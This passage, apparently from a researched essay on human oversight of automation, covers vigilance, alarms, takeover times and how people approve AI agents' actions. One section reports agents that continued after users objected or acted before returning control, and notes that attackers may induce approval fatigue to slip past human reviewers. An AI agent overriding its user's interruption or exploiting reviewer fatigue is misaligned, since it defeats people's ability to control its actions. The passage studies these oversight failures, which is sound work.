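Suppose d′ is 2, one event in a hundred is a fault, and misses and false alarms are equally harmful. The best c is then about 2.3, at which the controller reports only 10 per cent of faults. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best c is 0. A metro company that reprimands controllers for every needless stop, but rarely has a missed fault to reprimand them for, teaches them to use the stricter criterion.

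People also get worse at noticing signals the longer they keep watch. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had air force cadets spend two hours watching a pointer that moved once a second around a blank dial. A dozen times each half-hour, it jumped twice the usual distance. The cadets missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Later researchers attributed part of it to people needing stronger evidence before they report a signal, and part to people becoming less able to tell signals from non-signals, in proportions that vary with the task.

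Rarity makes people miss targets even without a long wait. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The effect also appears in trained professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 old cancer cases into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, and the radiologists there missed 30 per cent of them. When the same cases made up half of a test set, radiologists missed 12 per cent.

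The vigilance decrement may not carry over so readily. In a trial covering almost 1.2 million women in English breast screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tried to counter it by having the two radiologists read each batch in different orders, so that they would not tire on the same scans. This did not change how many cancers they found, and detection did not decline over a batch. Radiologists set their own pace and have something to examine in every image, whereas a metro controller on a quiet night shift is closer to Mackworth's cadets, who stared at a dial.

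### What an alarm can do

Most sentinels have an alarm so that they do not have to watch everything. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 10 wrong. The alarm catches 90 per cent of the errors but also goes off on 2 per cent of the correct decisions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Machine right | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

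Only 9 of the 209 alarms, about 4 per cent, are real. Catching all ten errors would barely change this (10 out of 210), because nearly all the alarms come from the huge number of correct decisions. The designer can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter criterion. An alarm with the same sensitivity, set to go off on 0.2 per cent of correct decisions, would catch about 7 errors and produce about 20 false alarms, so one alarm in four would be real.

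Whether that is an improvement depends on the controller. If she checks every alarm carefully, the looser setting is better because she would have nine faults to find instead of seven, though she would have to make 180 more checks. But people often stop answering unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most of their volunteers answered alarms at about the rate at which the alarms were genuine. A controller who answered alarms at random at that rate would check fewer than one of the nine real faults with the looser setting and about two of the seven with the stricter one.

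A good alarm creates a different problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers add alarms because people cannot stay attentive to a display where almost nothing happens, but that someone must then notice when the alarm itself fails. In the table, the sentinel gets no signal for the tenth error, and the more she relies on the alarm, the less likely she is to find that error.

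### Understanding what has happened

A person can notice that something is wrong and still not know what to do. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor was losing coolant. More than a hundred alarms went off in the control room. A light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Thinking there was too much water in the system, they cut back the emergency cooling.

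They had to work out what was happening in the plant under pressure, as people usually do when they have been outside the process until it fails. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then broke down. After the breakdown, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had decided by hand. They had perceived the information on the screen about as well as the others but had understood it less well. A sentinel can therefore have all the facts on a display and still lack situational awareness.

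Complacency, in the technical sense, means checking an automated process less than it needs. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simple simulator while a program watched the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. When the program's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed only about a third of its misses. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed about four-fifths. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the misses. Reviewing this and later research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. On this account, complacency has more to do with how people allocate their attention than with laziness, as when a controller sensibly watches her other screens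 because she has learned that one is nearly always right.

The best-known attempt to combine the findings is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. They took 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and correlated the ranks with performance. A correlation of 1 means that every step up in automation brought an improvement.

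| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after the automation failed. The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 only weakly supports the general rule designers often draw from these results, that a machine can safely tell a person what is going on but should leave her to choose the response. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from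 members of the same team. The participants were also students in all but four of the 18 experiments.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control rooms of nuclear plants, doubt that the trade-off holds in real work. They argue that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in complex ones. Their *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reported simulator experiments in which professional operators did not show the expected pattern. An operating crew has procedures, colleagues and years of training, which a student who learned the task that afternoon lacks. The safest reading is that the trade-off is a danger for a lone sentinel with little else to draw on, and that its size in an experienced team is unknown.

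### Acting in time

Automated driving gives researchers a convenient way to measure how fast people take over. The car drives, an alert sounds, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected the results of 129 such studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, depending mainly on how urgent the situation was and what the driver had been doing. Holding a phone, for example, slowed drivers considerably.

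Drivers vary widely in how long they need to take back control, so a designer who plans for the average driver leaves the slower half without enough time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. Their median time was 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds, during which a car at 108 kilometres an hour would travel more than 750 metres.

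Drivers also need time to regain control after they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that steering remained unsteady for 35 to 40 seconds after drivers took over. Takeover times therefore measure only how long a sentinel takes to start acting, and a sentinel who has to do something more delicate than brake will need longer.

The drivers in the takeover studies all had an alert. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and it alerted the driver only in the last fraction of a second. The driver had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An alert at 5.6 seconds might have been early enough for a typical driver in those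 studies. Without one, the sentinel had to spot the danger herself, after many hours in which the car had needed little from her.

### How many machines one person can watch

A firm saves little if every machine has its own sentinel. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle from neglect time (how long a machine runs acceptably without attention) and interaction time (how long the person needs to put it right). The limit is

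N = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1.

If a machine runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can look after 9/1 + 1 = 10 machines. She spends a minute on each in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs her again.

The formula assumes that machines need help at regular intervals, which they do not. Suppose the averages stay the same but requests arrive at random and vary in length, following the exponential distributions standard in queueing theory. The average wait before the person can begin on a request is then about two minutes with ten machines and about half a minute with five. Two minutes may be acceptable for a warehouse vehicle that stops when it needs help, but it is far too long for a car heading towards a pedestrian. The number of machines one person can supervise therefore depends above all on whether the machines can wait safely.

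Robotaxi companies have built their operations around vehicles that can request help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent (Waymo, 2026). The real ratio is somewhat lower because not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, or less than two minutes of agents' time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

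These agents answer a vehicle's queries about confusing scenes, but the vehicle decides how to drive, so they are not quite sentinels. Waymo told reporters that its agents do not steer or drive and that only an event response team based in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told Senator Markey's office that its system acts on a remote suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The vehicle has to handle emergencies alone, so agents don't need to take over in a split second, but nobody is watching for an emergency the vehicle fails to recognise.

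Remote staff can introduce new errors by giving bad advice. In 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, questioned seven companies about their remote staff. All of them claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office concluded that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this. The companies also accepted different amounts of delay in the connection between vehicles and remote staff, and there was no common standard for how much is safe.

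Amazon's delivery drones, the 2020 framework's example of a sentinel's job, have moved further towards operating without one. Amazon began delivering to customers in California and Texas in late 2022. In May 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed it to fly drones beyond the sight of observers on the ground, relying on an onboard system that detects and avoids obstacles. That December, two drones crashed in the rain at a test site in Oregon. A software change had made their sensors more prone to false readings, and the software wrongly registered a landing and cut the motors at about 60 metres. A fall from that height takes about 3.5 seconds, and a person watching remotely could have done nothing about it. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in the spring.

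In October 2025 two Amazon drones, flying one behind the other, hit the boom of a construction crane in Arizona. Deliveries resumed within days, and Amazon said it had added visual inspections of the landscape for moving obstructions such as cranes. The inspections let people do part of their job in the hours before a flight, when they have time to look properly, rather than during it.

### People who approve the actions of AI agents

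AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many of them ask the user for permission before a risky step. The user then has to act as a sentinel on top of her other work, answering dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. She can get used to the prompts and approve actions without examining them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint statement by AI safety researchers, reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both consider this approval fatigue a core vulnerability. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attackers to cause such fatigue on purpose.

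The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's programming agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and in each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts. A second AI model, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

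The human reviewers added almost nothing to the machine. They refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. These results call for some caution, because Anthropic published them to support making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers had long sessions. And a blocking rate is of little use without the rate of false alarms, which Anthropic does not report for this experiment. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that people with their own files at stake could stop three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

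People did better in an experiment where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 60 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94 per cent of the actions the task needed. The formulas above give a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7, which indicates a bias towards approval. Overreach made up 39 per cent of the actions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. The tasks and people differed too, but research on rare targets would predict a gap in this direction.

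Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action individually. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. The study is a single-author preprint with small groups, and Yan assigned some participants to the rule-setting group without randomisation. Still, it gives little reason to expect rules to help the sentinel if she uses them to postpone decisions.

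Approving an action is harder when the mistake lies inside finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning code that passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have caught few of the mistakes. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

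Supervision can also narrow what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent that used websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms and preselected options. They fell for fewer tricks than usual in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they followed the agent's path through the page and paid less attention to the rest of it.

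When an agent works quickly, the user may lose the chance to intervene before reading anything. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, includes 54 cases in which a more autonomous agent returned control to the user only after consequential actions had begun or finished. In 42 others, the user objected or tried to interrupt but the agent carried on, so noticing the problem was not enough to stop it.

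Many users respond to the stream of prompts by switching it off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of damaged or lost files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some prompts were impossible to judge because they showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to fatigue and the pressure to deliver, so users who skip the checks may not trust the agent.

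Sending fewer cases to the person can therefore make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with a model of a reviewer who tires, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of it. Suppose an agent issues 500 commands in a day, ten of them dangerous. If the user reviews all 500, on average one dangerous command falls among the first 50, where she catches 17 per cent, and nine fall later, where she catches 5 per cent, so she stops about 0.6 in total. If a filter sends her only 20 commands, including eight of the dangerous ones, she catches 17 per cent of the eight, or about 1.4. That is more than twice as many, even though the filter misses two. Both results are poor, though, and a filter that good could block the 20 commands itself. For the handover threshold, the burden of each extra review includes both the reviewer's time and a higher error rate on the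 reviews that follow.

### Remedies

Better alarms have the most direct effect on a sentinel's workload. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues (2014) cut the number of audible heart-monitor alarms on one unit by 89 per cent by changing the thresholds and replacing warnings that reset themselves with alarms a nurse had to answer. This shows that most of the alarms had been unnecessary, though the study was too small to show whether nurses missed fewer emergencies. An alarm can also give more information. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* counts an alarm that identifies the problem as a higher degree of automation than a general warning, and one that also recommends a response as higher still. More automation saves the sentinel time, but it may leave her less able to manage when the recommendation is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026)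 tested a redesigned display of an AI agent's activity on 12 people, who found errors faster with it.

Asking for a user's approval at better moments may help more than asking more often. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that users read the plans. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints during a task. If each of 30 steps has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one error, and a user who checks only at the end may have to redo most of the work. Zhou and colleagues placed the checks where a model predicted the shortest total time. Their 48 participants finished 13.5 per cent faster than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them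 preferred the checkpoints.

Planting test cases makes errors more frequent. In a process with 10 errors in 10,000 cases, adding 90 artificial ones raises the rate from 0.1 to about 1 per cent and lets the firm count how many the sentinel misses. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. There is fairly good evidence that this changes behaviour. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. False alarms rose, as one would expect if the practice had made people readier to report a target but no better at telling targets from other items.

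The effect may wear off quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. (Those 11 cases involved just six people.) Seeing their results halfway through the session seems to have helped more. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects before it and 51 per cent afterwards, although practice may explain some of the gain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in agents' output and having the work approved by someone who does not benefit from its approval.

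Mackworth's own findings support rotation, since cadets who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. European aviation rules apply the same idea to airport screeners, who normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch. However, rotation does not make targets less rare, and it reduces situational awareness because each new sentinel has to find out what has been going on. It therefore suits jobs where each case is independent better than jobs like running a power station.

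Periods of manual work counter complacency. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), participants did the gauge-monitoring task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of an otherwise automated session, and they noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. The laboratory task lasted a few hours at most, so the study gives little indication of how often a metro controller would need to run trains by hand. Manual work is only an option where a person can do the task safely. A controller can practise on a quiet line at night, but nobody can take over from a program that makes thousands of decisions a second. Regular practice is also meant to prevent a separate problem, the long-term loss of skill.

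## Who goes first and who has the last word

When a sentinel can cancel a machine's action, the action takes effect only if the machine proposes it and the person lets it through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways for an organisation to judge projects. In a hierarchy, every judge in turn must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one judge's approval is enough.

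Suppose a person and a machine each pass 90 per cent of good options and 10 per cent of bad ones, and their errors are independent. The probability that both pass an option is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it is good and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is bad. The probability that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 if it is good and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 if it is bad.

| Rule | Good options passed | Bad options passed |
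|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 90% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 99% | 19% |

When a sentinel has a veto, an action goes ahead only if both she and the first decision-maker approve it. Her veto cuts the share of bad actions that get through from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but raises the share of good actions rejected from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the stakes. Suppose a firm considers 100 options, of which 80 are good and worth $100 each and 20 are bad and cost $1,000 each. A single judge earns the firm $5,200, which is $7,200 from good options minus $2,000 lost on bad ones. Requiring both judges to approve earns $6,280, and accepting either one's approval earns $4,120. When error rates are this symmetrical, requiring both is best if the firm would lose money by passing everything, as it would here. If passing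 everything would make money, accepting either is best. A veto therefore suits high-risk processes, which is where the 2020 framework puts the sentinel.

A second review also costs money. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from further evaluation against its cost. In the example, the machine passes 74 options (72 good and 2 bad) to the person, whose review earns the firm an extra $1,080. This is worthwhile if reviewing each option costs less than about $14.60. If she went first, she would have to review all 100, and the same options would pass. When the judges are independent, the order affects only the cost, but it also affects the result when the first judge influences the second or the second continues the first's work.

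### When errors coincide

If the two judges' decisions on each kind of option have a correlation ρ, the probability that both pass an option is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the probability that one of them passes it. For good options this comes to 0.81 + 0.09ρ, and for bad ones to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. One can picture ρ as the share of cases in which the second judge simply copies the first, while judging independently in the rest.

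Even a little copying lets many more bad options through. At ρ = 0.1, they get through at a rate of 1.9 per cent, almost twice the rate with independent judges. At ρ = 0.5, the rate is 5.5 per cent, and the veto's gain in the example falls by half, from $1,080 to $540. At ρ = 1, the second gate has no effect.

In practice, humans and machines tend to make errors on the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI model had allowed. If their errors had been independent of the model's, they would have refused about 16, based on their overall refusal rate. Presumably the commands the model allowed were also harder for a person to recognise as dangerous.

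A third judge can reduce both kinds of error. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule under which a person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person decides. With the error rates above and independent judges, this rule passes 97.2 per cent of good options and only 2.8 per cent of bad ones. It would earn the firm $7,216 but would need 118 human reviews instead of 74.

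A majority vote among three equally accurate people would do just as well, but it needs at least two people for every case. Berger and colleagues tested their rule on six existing data sets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than such a vote and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. Their simulations show that the rule cannot beat both the majority vote and the machine alone if the machine's decisions closely match people's and people's closely match each other's. Earlier research suggests that people's decisions resemble other people's more than a machine's, which is a reason to make one of the first two judges a machine.

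### When one side continues the other's work

Gates apply to finished options, but in many tasks one side starts and the other continues from there, as when an analyst specifies a study and a program extends it. With AI, the machine usually goes first, producing many drafts or options for a person to select from and refine. In *When Should AI Follow?* (since revised), Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) used a simulation to ask whether the opposite order works better.

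A task in their model is a chain of steps, each of which turns out adequate (1) or inadequate (0). Three numbers describe the work:

- N, the scope, is the number of steps in one side's task. The machine's task is always longer than the person's.
- K, the coupling within a task, is the number of preceding steps that influence the next one.
- C, the coupling across agents, is the number of the first side's steps that the other side inherits as its starting history. If C is 0, they work separately.

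Each side chooses its next step by computing a weighted average of the last K steps. If the average is at least 0.5, the next step is a 1; otherwise it is a 0. A side that starts without any history takes its first K steps by coin toss. Each side's payoff is the share of its steps that are 1s, and the joint payoff is the average of the two. The weights depend on the type of memory. Suppose the last four steps, oldest to newest, were 1, 1, 0, 0.

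| Memory | Stands for | Weights | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-weighted | A person | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average 0.3, so 0 |
| Uniform | A machine | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Average 0.5, so 1 |
| Memoryless | A machine searching at random | None | Coin toss |

The recency weights reflect evidence that people rely more on recent events, especially when a task is long or complicated. Uniform weights represent software that applies its rule the same way however long the task is. Sen and Jakkaraju don't claim that real AI systems average their past steps like this.

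The machine does best after a strong human start because, with uniform memory, it repeats whichever step was more common among those it inherited. Suppose it inherits the steps 1, 0, 1, 1. The average is 0.75, so its next step is a 1. This replaces the oldest step in the window, so the average cannot fall, and every later step is also a 1. If the machine inherits 0, 1, 0, 0 instead, the average is 0.25 and every later step is a 0.

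Random search ignores the start it inherits, so on average half its steps are 1s. That is worse than continuing a good start but better than continuing a bad one. In the simulations, random search had a modest but consistent advantage after a weak human start, including in long tasks. The paper compares this to raising the randomness of a language model's output to rescue a brainstorming session that began with a poor idea.

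If the machine goes first, the person inherits its steps and gives the most weight to the latest ones. The newer half gets 70 per cent of the weight in a window of four steps and 74 per cent in a window of 20. A longer history therefore mostly adds steps that the person discounts. In the simulations, the gains from an AI-first order fell markedly once C was more than about twice the machine's K. They fell further when the machine's task was more than five times as long as the person's. Even at the lengths that worked best, the machine generated over 3.5 times as many promising interim solutions as the person used.

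Some of the model's other results are harder to accept. Adding a 1 cannot lower the recency-weighted average either, and adding a 0 cannot raise it. Under the rules as the paper states them, the first step calculated from either kind of memory therefore determines all the later ones. Yet Sen and Jakkaraju describe people as moving in and out of successful runs. They also found that, when the two sides work separately, the best length for the machine's task is about five times the person's, and they explain this partly by the growing chance of getting stuck in failure as a task gets longer. Neither the description nor the explanation fits these rules. The ranking after good and bad starts is more reliable because it follows directly from them.

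The comparison between the two orders is also lopsided. The average payoff when a machine followed a high-performing person exceeded the best payoff in any AI-first setting. But nobody in the model has any skill. A person who starts a task begins with coin tosses, and "high-performing" describes the runs that turned out well. The paper does not describe a matching selection of AI-first runs in which the machine began well. It also includes no simulations of two people or two machines in sequence, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the pairing and how much from the good start.

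The advice to couple human and machine tightly when the human is an expert is uncertain too. The main analysis supports deep coupling, but in the sensitivity analysis payoffs are highest and most stable when C is only 2 to 4.

Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that their agents are stylised and their payoffs additive. The joint payoff is an average, so the pair can never outperform the better partner, which rules out complementarity in the usual sense. They use a weaker definition, under which a mixed pair only has to beat two agents of the same type. Searching also carries no penalty in the model, and each agent is equally capable at every step, whereas real AI can be excellent at one step and poor at the next. Real systems' errors are also often confident and systematic, which random search does not represent.

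### The merger experiment

Sen and Jakkaraju tested the ranking outside the simulation by trying to predict how share prices respond to mergers. They measured the response as the cumulative abnormal return, the price movement around an announcement beyond what would be expected from the market. They fitted models to 16,930 deals from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on another 16,930 from 2014 to 2020.

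In the expert-first arrangement, five characteristics of a deal came from theory about mergers. The researchers entered these three at a time, in ten combinations. LASSO, a form of regression that drops terms with little predictive value, then chose among the three variables and their pairwise interactions. In the machine-first arrangement, the search covered all seven available variables and their 21 interactions, and LASSO represented a manager who picks the important ones afterwards. A third model, representing a novice, used everything without a filter and had 99 parameters.

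| Arrangement | Prediction error compared with a naive forecast |
|---|---|
| Expert first (average of ten models) | +0.17% |
| Machine first, then a filter | +0.19% |
| Novice, no filter | +0.28% |

The naive forecast was the average return in the earlier period, and none of the models beat it. Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted better than the machine-first model, three of them by a statistically significant margin, and all ten beat the novice's model. The novice's model fitted the old deals best and the new ones worst, the usual sign of overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its data.

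This is weak evidence about people, because the experiment had no human participants and the same statistical method was used for the machine in one arrangement and the manager in the other. The experiment in effect compares a short list of variables chosen on theoretical grounds with a long list trimmed by a program. The short list did slightly better, but a real manager might choose from the long list better or worse than LASSO did. The novice's model is also a poor match for random search, as the authors concede.

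### Blocking managers' price changes

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, provides better evidence on who should have the last word. Its algorithm forecasts demand at 15 discount levels and chooses one for each product in each country, within limits such as a maximum weekly change. Category managers, each specialising in one part of the range, can then override the algorithm, but only to lower a price. They set the same discount in every country. In the period studied, their changes affected about 7 per cent of daily prices and accounted for 15 per cent of revenue and 7 per cent of profit.

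Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked managers' changes to an algorithm's prices in two randomised experiments. One covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the worse half of the managers' changes, judged by the profit margins the company predicted under the human and the algorithmic price. The managers did not know about this experiment, so they could not adjust their proposals. The other experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries, covered about 650,000 products and blocked every change. The table shows the effects on products for which managers had set a discount.

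| Effect of blocking | Worst-rated half of changes, 12 countries | All changes, eight countries |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) |

The 237 per cent figure looks large partly because the starting point was small: without blocking, one half of the products in that experiment would have made a profit and the other half a loss. The 13 per cent fall in the larger experiment has a margin of error from a fall of about 29 per cent to a rise of 4 per cent, so it does not show that the managers' changes were useful on average.

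The average combines good and bad changes, which had very different effects. In the eight-country experiment, blocking the better-rated half of the managers' changes reduced profit on those products by 32 per cent, while blocking the worse-rated half raised it by about 10 per cent, though this increase could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues therefore suggest letting people override the algorithm but using the predicted margins to block their worst changes, so people would have the last word only on changes the machine didn't block.

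The managers know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, which could explain their good changes. But the predicted margins come from the company's own algorithmic tools, so those tools could already predict which human prices would do well. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm didn't choose these prices itself because its limits on price changes sometimes rule out a better price, whereas a manager can exceed them. If so, some of the gain comes from managers being free to exceed the limits, and the company might get part of it by relaxing them. The bad changes probably come largely from the uniform discounts. When the experimenters blocked the managers' changes, prices varied more between countries, as one would expect if demand differs by country.

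Three of the four authors worked for Zalando. Both experiments were also short for a business in which unsold clothes lose value at the end of the season. A discount that lowers profit this fortnight may prevent a larger loss later, and managers told the researchers they sometimes cut prices to deal with overstocking.

### Bankers with the final say

At one of Germany's largest savings banks, giving people the last word made little difference to accuracy. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73 per cent of the time on loans it had not seen. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the network's risk rating, and made a final recommendation on whether to invest. They could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

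The bankers moved towards the machine's view after seeing its rating, but their final recommendations still differed from the machine's in 30 per cent of cases. Those recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the machine alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 27 bankers, the true effect could plausibly be between a loss of about 8 points and a gain of about 2, so the paper's conclusion that human involvement does not compromise quality is a little too strong.

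In a yes-or-no decision, overruling a machine improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. The bankers overruled the machine in 30 per cent of cases and lost 3 percentage points of accuracy, which means they were right in about 45 per cent of those cases and the machine in 55. Their result was close to chance, which is not surprising, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan that the machine had used. Zalando's managers had information of their own and chose which products to change, whereas the bankers had to give a final answer on every loan. Having the last word is more useful when people have information the machine lacks and can leave the other cases alone.

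The value of involving a person also depends on what is measured. In a study by Yang and colleagues, bankers did little to improve the quality of an AI's investment advice but made customers more willing to follow it. The analysis covered 130 customers visiting two branches, who decided whether to invest in ten loans, first on their own and then with advice from either the AI or a banker who had worked with it. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it in 79 per cent of cases when it came from a banker with AI and 68 per cent when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the estimated difference was 15.5 percentage points, most of it from the riskier loans.

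Some customers received the banker's advice without learning that she had used AI, and they followed it about as often as those who were told. This suggests that customers did not expect the combination to be especially accurate. A further online experiment suggested that they followed the advice because of emotional trust in the human adviser. Customers gained from that trust, with final payoffs an estimated 45 per cent higher than with the AI's advice, but only because the advice was mostly sound (seven of the ten recommendations were right from either source). If the advice had been bad, the same trust would presumably have cost them money.

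### Seeing the machine's answer first

The bankers had to judge each loan before they saw the machine's rating. If they had seen the rating first, it might have acted as an anchor, a starting value that pulls later judgements towards it. In the two-gate model, anchoring raises ρ, because the second judge's answer depends more on the first judge's. A sentinel with a veto is especially exposed to anchoring, because if she receives only the actions that the machine has passed, she knows its answer before she looks at the case. Mixing in some actions that the machine has rejected would make its answer less obvious.

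In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and user reviews of a product. The summary had more influence on their attitude to the product and their intention to buy it when they read the summary first. The reviews had the same influence in either position. However, the participants had no expertise to defend, and their task was to form an opinion rather than find a correct answer.

Experts who commit to a judgement first still take the machine's advice into account. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. Their final estimates gave slightly more weight to their own first judgement than to the recommendation. Nearly equal weights are close to ideal when two judges are equally good and their errors are independent. The AI influenced the pathologists more under time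 pressure, so a sentinel with seconds to decide may be a less independent check than an untimed test would suggest.

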